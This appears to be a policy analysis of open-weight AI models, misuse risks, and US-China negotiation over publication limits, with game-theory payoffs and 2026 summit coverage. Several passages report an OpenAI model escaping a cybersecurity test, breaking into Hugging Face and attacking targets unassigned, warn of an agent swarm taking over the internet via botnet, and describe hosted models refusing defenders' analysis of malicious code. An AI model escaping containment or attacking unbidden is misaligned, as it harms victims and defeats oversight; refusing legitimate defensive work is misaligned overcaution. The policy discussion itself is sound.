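Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills. A model that understands large programs and can work through a long task is well prepared to attack software. Moonshot's extra training made K3.1 Pro much better at this kind of programming, and it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A company that filtered out hacking more thoroughly might make its model worse at programming. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus are probably easier to leave out, because most users never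 need anything like them.

Another drawback of filtering is that, unlike classifiers, it affects every user equally. A hosted service can let a verified vaccine researcher ask questions that it blocks for others, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the researcher can't get it either. A developer could address this by publishing a filtered model and keeping an unfiltered one on its own servers for trusted users.

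### What criminals do with open models

Most of the recent evidence of real misuse concerns hacking. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen AI-driven attacks increase since September 2026, with incidents in several sectors. The attackers use tools that let an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion. Security professionals originally built these tools to test their own defences. The NCSC says the attacks have become faster, cheaper and larger in scale, largely because of the wide availability of the tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

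The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The report mentions them alongside open models, so it supports the claim that criminals use open models but also suggests that some would turn to resellers if open models disappeared. That switch would still be an improvement if the hosted models refused more requests and the companies could find and close the accounts.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already get. AI has made familiar attacks take less effort and persist longer, but ordinary security measures still work against them. Organisations that neglect those measures are now at greater risk.

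Tests suggest that the danger is increasing with each release. In the July tests, Kimi K3 tried ten times to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack once. Earlier open models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 averaged only 11 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5 with their safeguards turned off. The network had no active defenders, so a real company might have stopped the attack much earlier. But K3.1 Pro is considerably more capable than K3.

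The evidence on biological misuse comes from experiments on what open models could help someone do, such as those Loke and Casper mention. These experiments can show that a model gives accurate answers, but not how many people would act on them. Governments may reasonably want to act before finding out, because one successful biological attack could kill far more people than one computer intrusion.

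### Who benefits from open models

In the summer of 2026, a defender needed an open model after an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports that Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

The refusals were a predictable result of the safeguards, because code that attacks a network looks the same whether an attacker or a victim asks about it. A hosted service can try to tell the two apart by checking users' identities, but a victim may not have time to apply for special access during an attack. If hosted models are to replace open ones for this work, companies will have to approve defenders in advance or within minutes.

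Academic researchers benefit for similar reasons. They can examine an open model's internal workings, run it without sending private data to another company, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model later. Loke and Casper add that researchers in any country can check an open model against a safety standard without having to trust its developer. With a closed model, outsiders have to rely on whatever access the developer grants. Safety research would therefore suffer if every capable model were closed.

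Open models are also cheaper. According to figures from Mozilla that Hall cites, Chinese open-weight models were seven of the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models from many companies. Any company with enough chips can host an open model, and this competition helps keep prices low. Other hosts also help when the developer runs short of chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to meet some of that demand.

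Lower prices probably matter most in poorer countries. A company there can adapt an open model to a local language and keep using it even if a foreign supplier raises its prices or withdraws the service. It may still have to rent foreign chips to run the largest models, so open weights only reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers.

Many of these benefits don't require the most dangerous capabilities. A model can translate, tutor students or summarise medical records without information on how to make a virus more contagious. A developer could filter out such information before publishing the model and lose little of its usefulness for those tasks. Cybersecurity is the difficult case, because defenders need nearly the same abilities as attackers.

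Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar ones. He also objects to a few companies controlling the most powerful systems.

His argument is convincing about models that are already public. Withholding a new American model as capable as K3.1 Pro would do little to protect anyone from hackers who can download K3.1 Pro. His argument is weaker about models more capable than any yet published, because withholding their weights still keeps new capabilities from criminals. But that protection lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable model, so the Chinese companies would have to withhold their weights too.

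### What hosted safeguards can't prevent

Hosted safeguards can fail even when the classifier works. During tests by Sharma and colleagues, a bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. Stealing a model's weights also gives a thief the same access as downloading open weights. Companies that rely on hosting therefore need strong security, as Christiano argued when discussing pauses.

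AI agents create further difficulties because they can take actions as well as answer questions. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A classifier trained to recognise instructions for a chemical weapon may not flag an agent that copies files, changes a password and connects to another machine, even when those steps together amount to data theft.

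The safeguards also don't bind the company that runs them. Anthropic created examples for its classifiers with a version of its model that it had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Moonshot trained the version of K3.1 Pro that solved 90.5% of the hacking tasks. Government testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. These uses were legitimate, but the same access would let a developer or a government use a model for purposes that the public service forbids.

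Limits on who can use a model would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either. No customer told OpenAI's model to carry it out, and OpenAI had never published the model's weights.

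## Why a misuse agreement faces different incentives

One laboratory can undo another's restraint by publishing an equally capable model, so each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to allow, as it does with a pause. But the payoffs differ, and a small game with illustrative numbers shows how.

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each have a model that could help criminals or terrorists carry out serious attacks. Each government either lets its laboratory publish the weights or makes it withhold them. A country that publishes alone gains 2 in customers and influence. If both publish, they share the market and gain 1 each. If either publishes, each country loses 3, because attackers anywhere can download the model and use it against either country. A second publication adds no harm, since the attackers already have what they need. The last column shows the results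 if the harm from attacks is only 1.5 for each country.

| What happens | Payoff if attacks cost 3 | Payoff if attacks cost 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries withhold | 0 | 0 |
| A country publishes alone | −1 | 0.5 |
| A country withholds while the other publishes | −3 | −1.5 |
| Both countries publish | −2 | −0.5 |

When the harm from attacks is 3, a country whose rival withholds gets 0 if it also withholds and −1 if it publishes, so it has no reason to break the deal. If its rival publishes, it will suffer the attacks anyway and does better to publish as well. This is a stag hunt, in which withholding is stable as long as each country trusts the other to withhold. With these numbers, a country should withhold if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. If the harm is 5, a 25% likelihood is enough.

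When attacks cause a loss of 1.5, the prisoner's dilemma returns. Publishing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries publish and get −0.5 each, although each would get 0 if both withheld. The incentives change when the loss reaches 2, which is what a country gains by publishing alone. If the loss is less than 1, the two countries have nothing to negotiate, because both do better when both publish.

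### What a country risks by trusting the other

A country that pauses while its rival advances could lose all influence over the most advanced AI. A misuse agreement carries much less of this risk, because both countries can keep training stronger models and using them, including for the spying and hacking that neither is likely to give up. In the table, if a country withholds while its rival publishes, its payoff is only 1 lower than if it had published too. It can also still use its best models to defend itself.

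Cheating is also easier to detect. A secret training project might go on for months, but a laboratory can't win customers with weights nobody knows about. Once it publishes them, the other country can download and test them the same day. But a government could quietly give the weights to a friendly armed group, or let them leak and blame thieves. It is also harder to tell when a company runs a hosted service without its classifiers, though inspectors could open an account and send test requests.

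However, a country can't recall published weights even if it discovers them at once, whereas a country that discovers a secret project early can restart its own research in time. This is why AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Any threat meant to deter publication therefore has to concern what happens after the weights are released.

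Such a threat could work because laboratories release new models often. Suppose the loss from attacks is 1.5 and China publishes alone, gaining 0.5 once. If the United States then permits publication too, China loses 0.5 with every later generation of models compared with a working deal, so after two more generations it is worse off than if it had complied. Moonshot published one flagship model in late July and the next in early November, so two generations might take less than a year. American companies may not want to publish their weights as a punishment, so shutting Chinese AI products out of the American market would be a more believable threat. But if one published model helped someone start a pandemic, no later penalty would make up for the harm.

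### Why Chinese laboratories publish

The game's least realistic assumption is that both countries gain equally from publishing. Chinese laboratories depend on open weights to reach foreign customers. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous by publishing its own. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its hosted service. Cheung and Wang (2026) quote the remark in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, and add that open models let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the software people use.

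Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese start-ups also lack the chips to serve their users and train the next model at the same time, a shortage that outside hosts can ease. Alibaba needs this help less because it has a large cloud business. Earlier in 2026 it sold the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through its own service, and Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial. It went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Chinese companies can evidently accept closed models when they have enough chips and customers, so their preference for open weights might weaken if they had more of both.

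The Chinese government gains influence from open models too. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries obtain AI. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept Chinese technical standards. A ban on publishing the best models would weaken Beijing's new offer to developing countries.

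By contrast, a hosted-only rule would burden the leading American companies very little, and it would make other countries more dependent on services that Washington can interrupt. On June 12, 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew them for all users. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) expects it to be hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones might suddenly become unavailable.

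Unequal gains from publishing can prevent a deal even when the harm is large. Suppose attacks still do 3 units of harm to each country, but publishing is worth 4 to China and nothing to the United States. If China publishes, it gains 1 on net and the United States loses 3. The two countries together would be better off if China withheld, but China would agree only if the United States offered it at least 1 in return, and the United States should be willing to offer up to 3.

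A hosted-only rule would also hurt many American companies. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Cursor among the users of Chinese models. Some people in Washington would rather compete than restrict. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China. In the game, that approach would move the two countries towards the outcome in which both publish, which is tolerable only if the safer models cause less harm.

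### How much harm Beijing expects

Whether withholding is stable depends on how much harm the Chinese government expects from a published model. It could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not regard any model published by August 2026 as an unacceptable risk. He doubts they worry much about dissidents using open models, because identity checks and surveillance make it hard to organise online in China.

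Hacking worries them more, but open models may not add much to the risk China already faces. American intelligence agencies have stronger models and could already attack Chinese systems. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most other people lack the compute to use the largest models on a scale that would threaten China. Webster makes a related point about Anthropic's Mythos. A skilled team with a great deal of compute used it to find long-standing flaws in widely used software, and an ordinary criminal who downloaded a similar model would lack both the skill and the compute.

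These arguments suggest that the harm Beijing expects from hacking may still be too small to make withholding stable. They have weakened since August, because British officials have reported a marked increase in attacks by criminals who use cheap open models. The expected harm could also rise suddenly. Webster thinks the leadership might change its mind after a laboratory demonstration of a pathogen designed with AI, or after a disaster traced to a Chinese model. He compares the second case to the recriminations China faced over Covid.

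Beijing already seems to be reconsidering. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, partly to keep control of advanced technology. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The effect of the final rules will depend largely on whether they treat publishing a general-purpose model as an export. A government could withhold weights either to keep its technology from rivals or because it fears terrorists.

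China may also be able to wait longer than the United States before deciding. Chinese experts have told Webster that American companies will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, because their models are more advanced. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This works only if the danger appears in the few months between an American model and its Chinese equivalent, before the Chinese weights are public.

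### Developers outside the deal

Washington and Beijing do not control every capable laboratory. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters that it promotes for programming and cyber defence. The company is selling it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). An agreement that made American and Chinese companies withhold their weights would increase the reward for staying outside it, because those businesses would have more reason to worry and Mistral would have fewer competitors.

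An outsider also makes each country less willing to rely on the other's restraint. In the version of the game where attacks lower payoffs by 3, a country should withhold only if there is at least a 50% chance that nobody else will publish. Suppose China thinks the United States and Mistral are each 70% likely to withhold. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both withhold is 49%, so China should publish.

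China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues more optimistically that a rule written now could hold because so few laboratories are involved. It names three in the United States and six in China. The list omits Mistral and Amazon, which published its open-weight model Ergo in December. Washington could regulate Amazon and has some influence over any foreign developer that needs advanced American chips, but covering Mistral would probably require France and the European Union to join the agreement.

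An agreement that left out some developers could still be useful if they were far enough behind. If the best of them needed six months to match a withheld model, the agreement would keep that capability from the public for about six months.

### Whether to negotiate about open weights

Loke and Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open weights are an unusually promising subject for American and Chinese negotiators, partly because each country could check the other's published models without inspectors. They also think the two governments want similar things, because both see open models as good for innovation and a serious accident could turn the public against open models in both countries. They propose a working group of technical experts, which could later write shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps agree on capabilities that no developer should release.

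A month later, in the Brookings article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised against negotiating over open-source policy. They would let experts discuss how to make open models more secure, but they think Beijing would see any pressure to restrict those models as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Such pressure would also contradict American policy, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encourages open models. MacCarthy and Schonander specifically reject offering China better chips in return for limits on its open models.

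Both articles propose starting with experts comparing methods, but they differ on whether the comparison should lead to agreed limits. MacCarthy and Schonander follow Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who wants each country to reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). He argues that a country that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

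This approach could be enough if Beijing comes to believe that publishing a dangerous model would do China more harm than good. Beijing would then want to withhold such models as long as it expected others to do the same, and regular talks could give it some confidence that they would. Shared test results might also raise Beijing's estimate of the harm. But if Beijing accepts the evidence and still expects to gain by publishing, exchanging information would give it no reason to stop. Washington would then have to offer something in return, which is the kind of bargaining that MacCarthy, Schonander and Sheehan want to avoid.

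The plan in MacCarthy's other article, published the same day as the Brookings one, could serve as an offer. It would let American hosts carry a foreign open model only if the model passed a safety certification. Independent auditors would test for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. This would put pressure on Chinese developers, but it would also give them secure access to American customers while Washington is considering bans. Market access might be a better incentive than chips, because Washington could withdraw it if a company broke the rules.

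American politics would make any such offer difficult. Lawfare reports that some proposals would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. CEPA's *Americas AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that industry opponents of a ban argue closed models are not inherently safer, since intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders don't notice. Washington would therefore have to persuade its own companies to accept the limits it was asking China to adopt.

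### Delaying a release

Governments have options between immediate publication of model weights and permanent secrecy, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also argues. The smallest change would be to delay publication. Moonshot offered its last two flagship models as hosted services for less than two weeks before it published the weights, and an agreement could lengthen that period to several months.

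A delay would help mainly against hacking, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries. Uren interprets the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking AI away from malicious people. If the agencies are right, withholding a model can only give defenders time.

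That time could still change the payoffs. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, and the harm from publication falls in proportion. After four months, the harm would have fallen from 3 to 0.75, which is less than the 1 each country gains when both publish. Both would then do better to publish than to withhold forever. A temporary deal could therefore be easier to keep than a permanent one, because each laboratory would know when it could release its model.

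The delay would have commercial costs. A model that was three months behind when finished would be about seven months behind after a four-month wait, and a competitor outside the deal could publish first. Defenders in both countries would also need to use the time to repair their systems. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it gave about 150 organisations in 15 countries early access so that they could do this. None was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing has less reason to wait if only American and allied defenders can prepare. It could give Chinese organisations early access to withheld Chinese models, but these are weaker than the best American ones.

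### Filtering out narrow capabilities

Filtering suits biology better, because nobody can repair the human body the way a company repairs software. In the game, a laboratory that withholds a model loses all the customers it would have won. If it could publish the model without the dangerous knowledge, it would lose only the few customers who wanted that knowledge. Laboratories might therefore accept a filtering rule even if they didn't trust one another.

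A rule on hacking is harder to write, because the skill overlaps with programming. The Chinese scholar Huang Li, whose work Cheung and Wang describe, would ban publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The part about weapons is narrow, but the part about vulnerabilities could cover almost every good programming model.

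Moonshot set itself a more modest limit when it filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying that it aims not to publish weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A treaty could adopt a similar rule, allowing developers to publish a model only if it was no better at hacking than the best open model already available. No laboratory would have to withhold what attackers could get elsewhere. But if a developer outside the treaty released a stronger model, the limit would rise for everyone. Small testing errors could also raise it, if each new model scored slightly higher than the last and still counted as equal.

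### Testing before release

A rule about dangerous capabilities needs tests to identify them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes deciding at each level of capability whether a model is safe to release under current conditions. A similar idea is gaining support in China. At a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, the scholar Chen Bing suggested three tiers. Basic models would need only registration, more advanced ones would need a security assessment, and those most important to national security would generally stay closed. This is still a scholar's proposal, but an agreement resembling it would look less like an American demand.

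Companies would be reluctant to give unreleased weights to a foreign government. Each country could instead test its own companies' models by an agreed method and announce the result. Once a company published its weights, the other country could repeat the test to check whether the first had reported its result honestly. This check would come too late to stop a dangerous release, but a government caught lying would have trouble persuading the other to accept its next result.

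The two countries would also have to decide how much to tell each other about testing, because a good test for a dangerous ability can reveal how to build that ability. Sheehan would accept sharing a method that made a rival's model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The tests should include models retrained to remove their safeguards, since attackers would do the same.

Neither government is ready to run such a system. China requires companies to register and test their models, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the country has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks. Responsibility is also divided in the United States. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the US testing programme is voluntary, covers closed models and explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Unless Washington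 changed this, a shared test would be mandatory for Chinese companies but voluntary for American ones.

### Licensing the hosts

A laboratory could also share its weights with selected companies without publishing them. These licensed hosts would run the model, screen requests with classifiers and pay the laboratory part of their revenue. Moonshot and Alibaba have already sought a share of revenue from outside companies that host their models, so this would build on an arrangement they want.

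Licensing would preserve much of what Chinese laboratories gain from openness. An American customer who distrusts a Chinese company's servers could use the same model through an American host, and several hosts could compete on price. Chinese banks and government offices that need to run models offline could license copies. Independent researchers and small companies would lose more, because they could no longer download the model and change it without permission.

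Every additional host would be another place where someone could steal the weights. Hosts outside the agreement could also offer other open models without safeguards. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the most sophisticated attackers would move to platforms beyond the United States' reach if it made hosts liable for harm. Licensing would therefore do more to stop attackers who depend on an ordinary cloud service than to stop those who can run a model themselves.

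## What companies proposed and what Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to change anything to comply, and the statement put no limit on how capable AI could become.

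In October 2025, Donald Trump met Xi in Busan for the first time since returning to office, and they talked mainly about trade. The Chinese account listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate. The presidents met again in Beijing in May 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that summit and the next one produced both Chinese promises to buy farm goods and a "Board of Trade" to arrange tariff cuts. The presidents did not agree on a channel for AI alerts until September.

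On July 23 the United States and China joined a statement backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Ministers from the 21 members of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, agreed to it at a meeting in Chengdu. Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, said it was the first APEC statement on AI in which ministers agreed to cooperate on open source. Taiwan belongs to APEC as an "economy", so the forum also offers a precedent for including it in an AI agreement without treating it as a country.

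APEC commitments do not bind members, and each government can decide what counts as "strong assurance." Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks the phrase helps governments that are hesitant about open models but want to test and use them. The phrase is equally useful to a government that wants its companies to keep publishing open models. That same month, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has weak safeguards. An agreement on misuse would have to specify which abilities a published model must not have.

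### Amodei's three steps

*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) traces September's argument about slowing down AI development to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for slowing down.

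Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and its progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

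Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Training would continue. The plan has three steps.

| Step | What Amodei proposed | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company with access like an employee's, check its safety promises and report incidents | Each company, alone if necessary |
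| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments |
| Global coordination | An attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and verifiable | The United States and other democracies |

When the essay appeared, only the first step, having evaluators watch a company, was binding on anyone. Anthropic committed itself to this step and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Evaluators do not slow a company down, but Amodei calls this the key step because a limit on pace is of little use unless somebody can check it. The precedent is the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

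Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend the time on alignment. The United States probably could not stop alone for that long, since China might catch up in three to six months. At half speed, American companies would take two years to make one year's progress, which would gain a year without China's cooperation. But most of the American lead in Gan's example would be gone by then, leaving the United States much less time to pause if something went wrong.

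Anthropic's publications differ on a full pause. In June, an essay from the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects, raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Amodei also called that month for binding regulation modelled on the agency that certifies aircraft. But he opposes a pause, even though he made the best-known call for slower AI in 2026. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, he describes stopping or pausing AI as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

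### The replies and the lawsuit

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, responded favourably within days. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) introduced their replies as "new commitments". That phrase is too strong, because a chief executive can agree that the industry should slow down without promising to do anything.

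In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial races but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company can benefit from a rule that holds everyone to the same pace, because its competitors would find it harder to overtake. That is a reason for someone else to set the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei's fears insincere or his plan wrong.

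On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the company leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could count as such an agreement. Good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and rejected its argument that the ban protected public safety.

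The subscribers still have to show that an agreement exists. Four executives can each say in public that they favour a slower pace without having agreed on anything. A promise to slow down if the others do would be much stronger evidence of an agreement. But if the companies are in a stag hunt, that promise is also the assurance they most need from one another.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks on safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because a company can test its own models more carefully without consulting anyone, but it can't agree on a common speed limit by itself. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limit for every company would largely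 avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not need to agree on a limit among themselves.

### Objections in Beijing and Washington

Amodei's own words partly support China's description of the idea as a "Cold War tactic". In his essay, he divides the world into democratic and authoritarian countries and promises to preserve the American lead. The November sequel adds that Washington should keep its export controls while it seeks China's cooperation. To Beijing, this could look like the freeze at ten to one, in which China promises to stay behind and gets no chips in return.

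However, the plan's first two steps restrict only American companies, and China would gain ground if those companies carried them out alone. A government using safety talk only to hold China back would be more likely to start with the third step. The objection is stronger against a treaty on these terms than against Amodei's request that American companies go first.

Trump resisted the idea too. When he met Xi at the White House in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a November report in The Straits Times. He has also called beating China the main thing that matters in AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). With Beijing suspicious and Washington unwilling, neither government publicly called for a slowdown going into the summit.

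### The September summit

Officials discussed AI the weekend before the summit, as part of talks on trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and concentrated on setting up a channel for incidents. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks two years earlier. Trade negotiators were already meeting often, but giving them the subject exposed AI safety to disputes over tariffs.

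Xi spent three days in Washington on his first state visit to the United States in 11 years. The two governments published separate accounts on September 25 and 26. Their passages on AI, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

Small differences show that the governments were not publishing a common text. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, throughout. The Chinese version calls the technology AI, although the White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Washington promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing promised it "in" November. Both wrote of the "next" exchange, so they presumably counted the September talks as the first.

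Other parts of the summit were much more specific. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists a Chinese agreement to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, a two-month extension of the trade truce, and Chinese export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl. Outsiders can later check whether the coal arrived, but on AI they could check only whether officials met again by the end of November.

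The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The memorandum may matter as much for AI as the dialogue does, because soldiers would have to decide how to respond to an attack of unclear origin.

Both governments presented the summit as a success in their own terms. People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) emphasised a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Two days later, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), China called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing the technology. Advancing AI is close to the opposite of what someone hoping for a slowdown would want from the dialogue.

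### What American companies promised afterwards

On September 29, three days after Xi returned to Beijing, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

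Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers how companies supervise their work but lets them decide how fast to go. Amodei still credits it with recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators, the part of his plan that has advanced furthest. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the evaluator METR had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

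These evaluators could later help with an international agreement, because they are learning what outsiders need to see to judge a training run and how a company can give them access without losing its secrets. But they are private American groups that work by agreement with the companies, so Beijing would have little reason to accept their word that the United States was keeping a treaty.

On November 30, Anthropic took its first steps that affect how fast it develops AI. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and that the wait may get longer over time. Anthropic also postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training,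 urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

The 14-day wait is short compared with the gap of perhaps nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested for a similar rule. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every three months, the wait would keep the newest one out of its research for about 15% of the time. Researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, so the wait would delay progress by well under two weeks for each model. The rule is still useful as a trial of whether a company can keep a model away from its own researchers.

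Delaying the training run probably hurts Anthropic more than its other promise does, but it may not slow the American frontier much, because OpenAI and Google can continue and one of them could take the lead. According to Lotz, OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails the same day, but echoing the call doesn't commit OpenAI to a delay. Anthropic can also change its mind, since it made both promises to itself and no other company loses any rights if it breaks them.

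In the sequel, Amodei therefore asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem and bind Anthropic's American competitors, but it would not bind anyone in China.

### Testing practices and military decisions

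In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent described what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times quotes his warning that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

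Better tests might change what Beijing wants its companies to publish, but exchanging tests would not require anyone to act on the results. The speech contained no promise of a common test or of a level of danger at which a company must stop.

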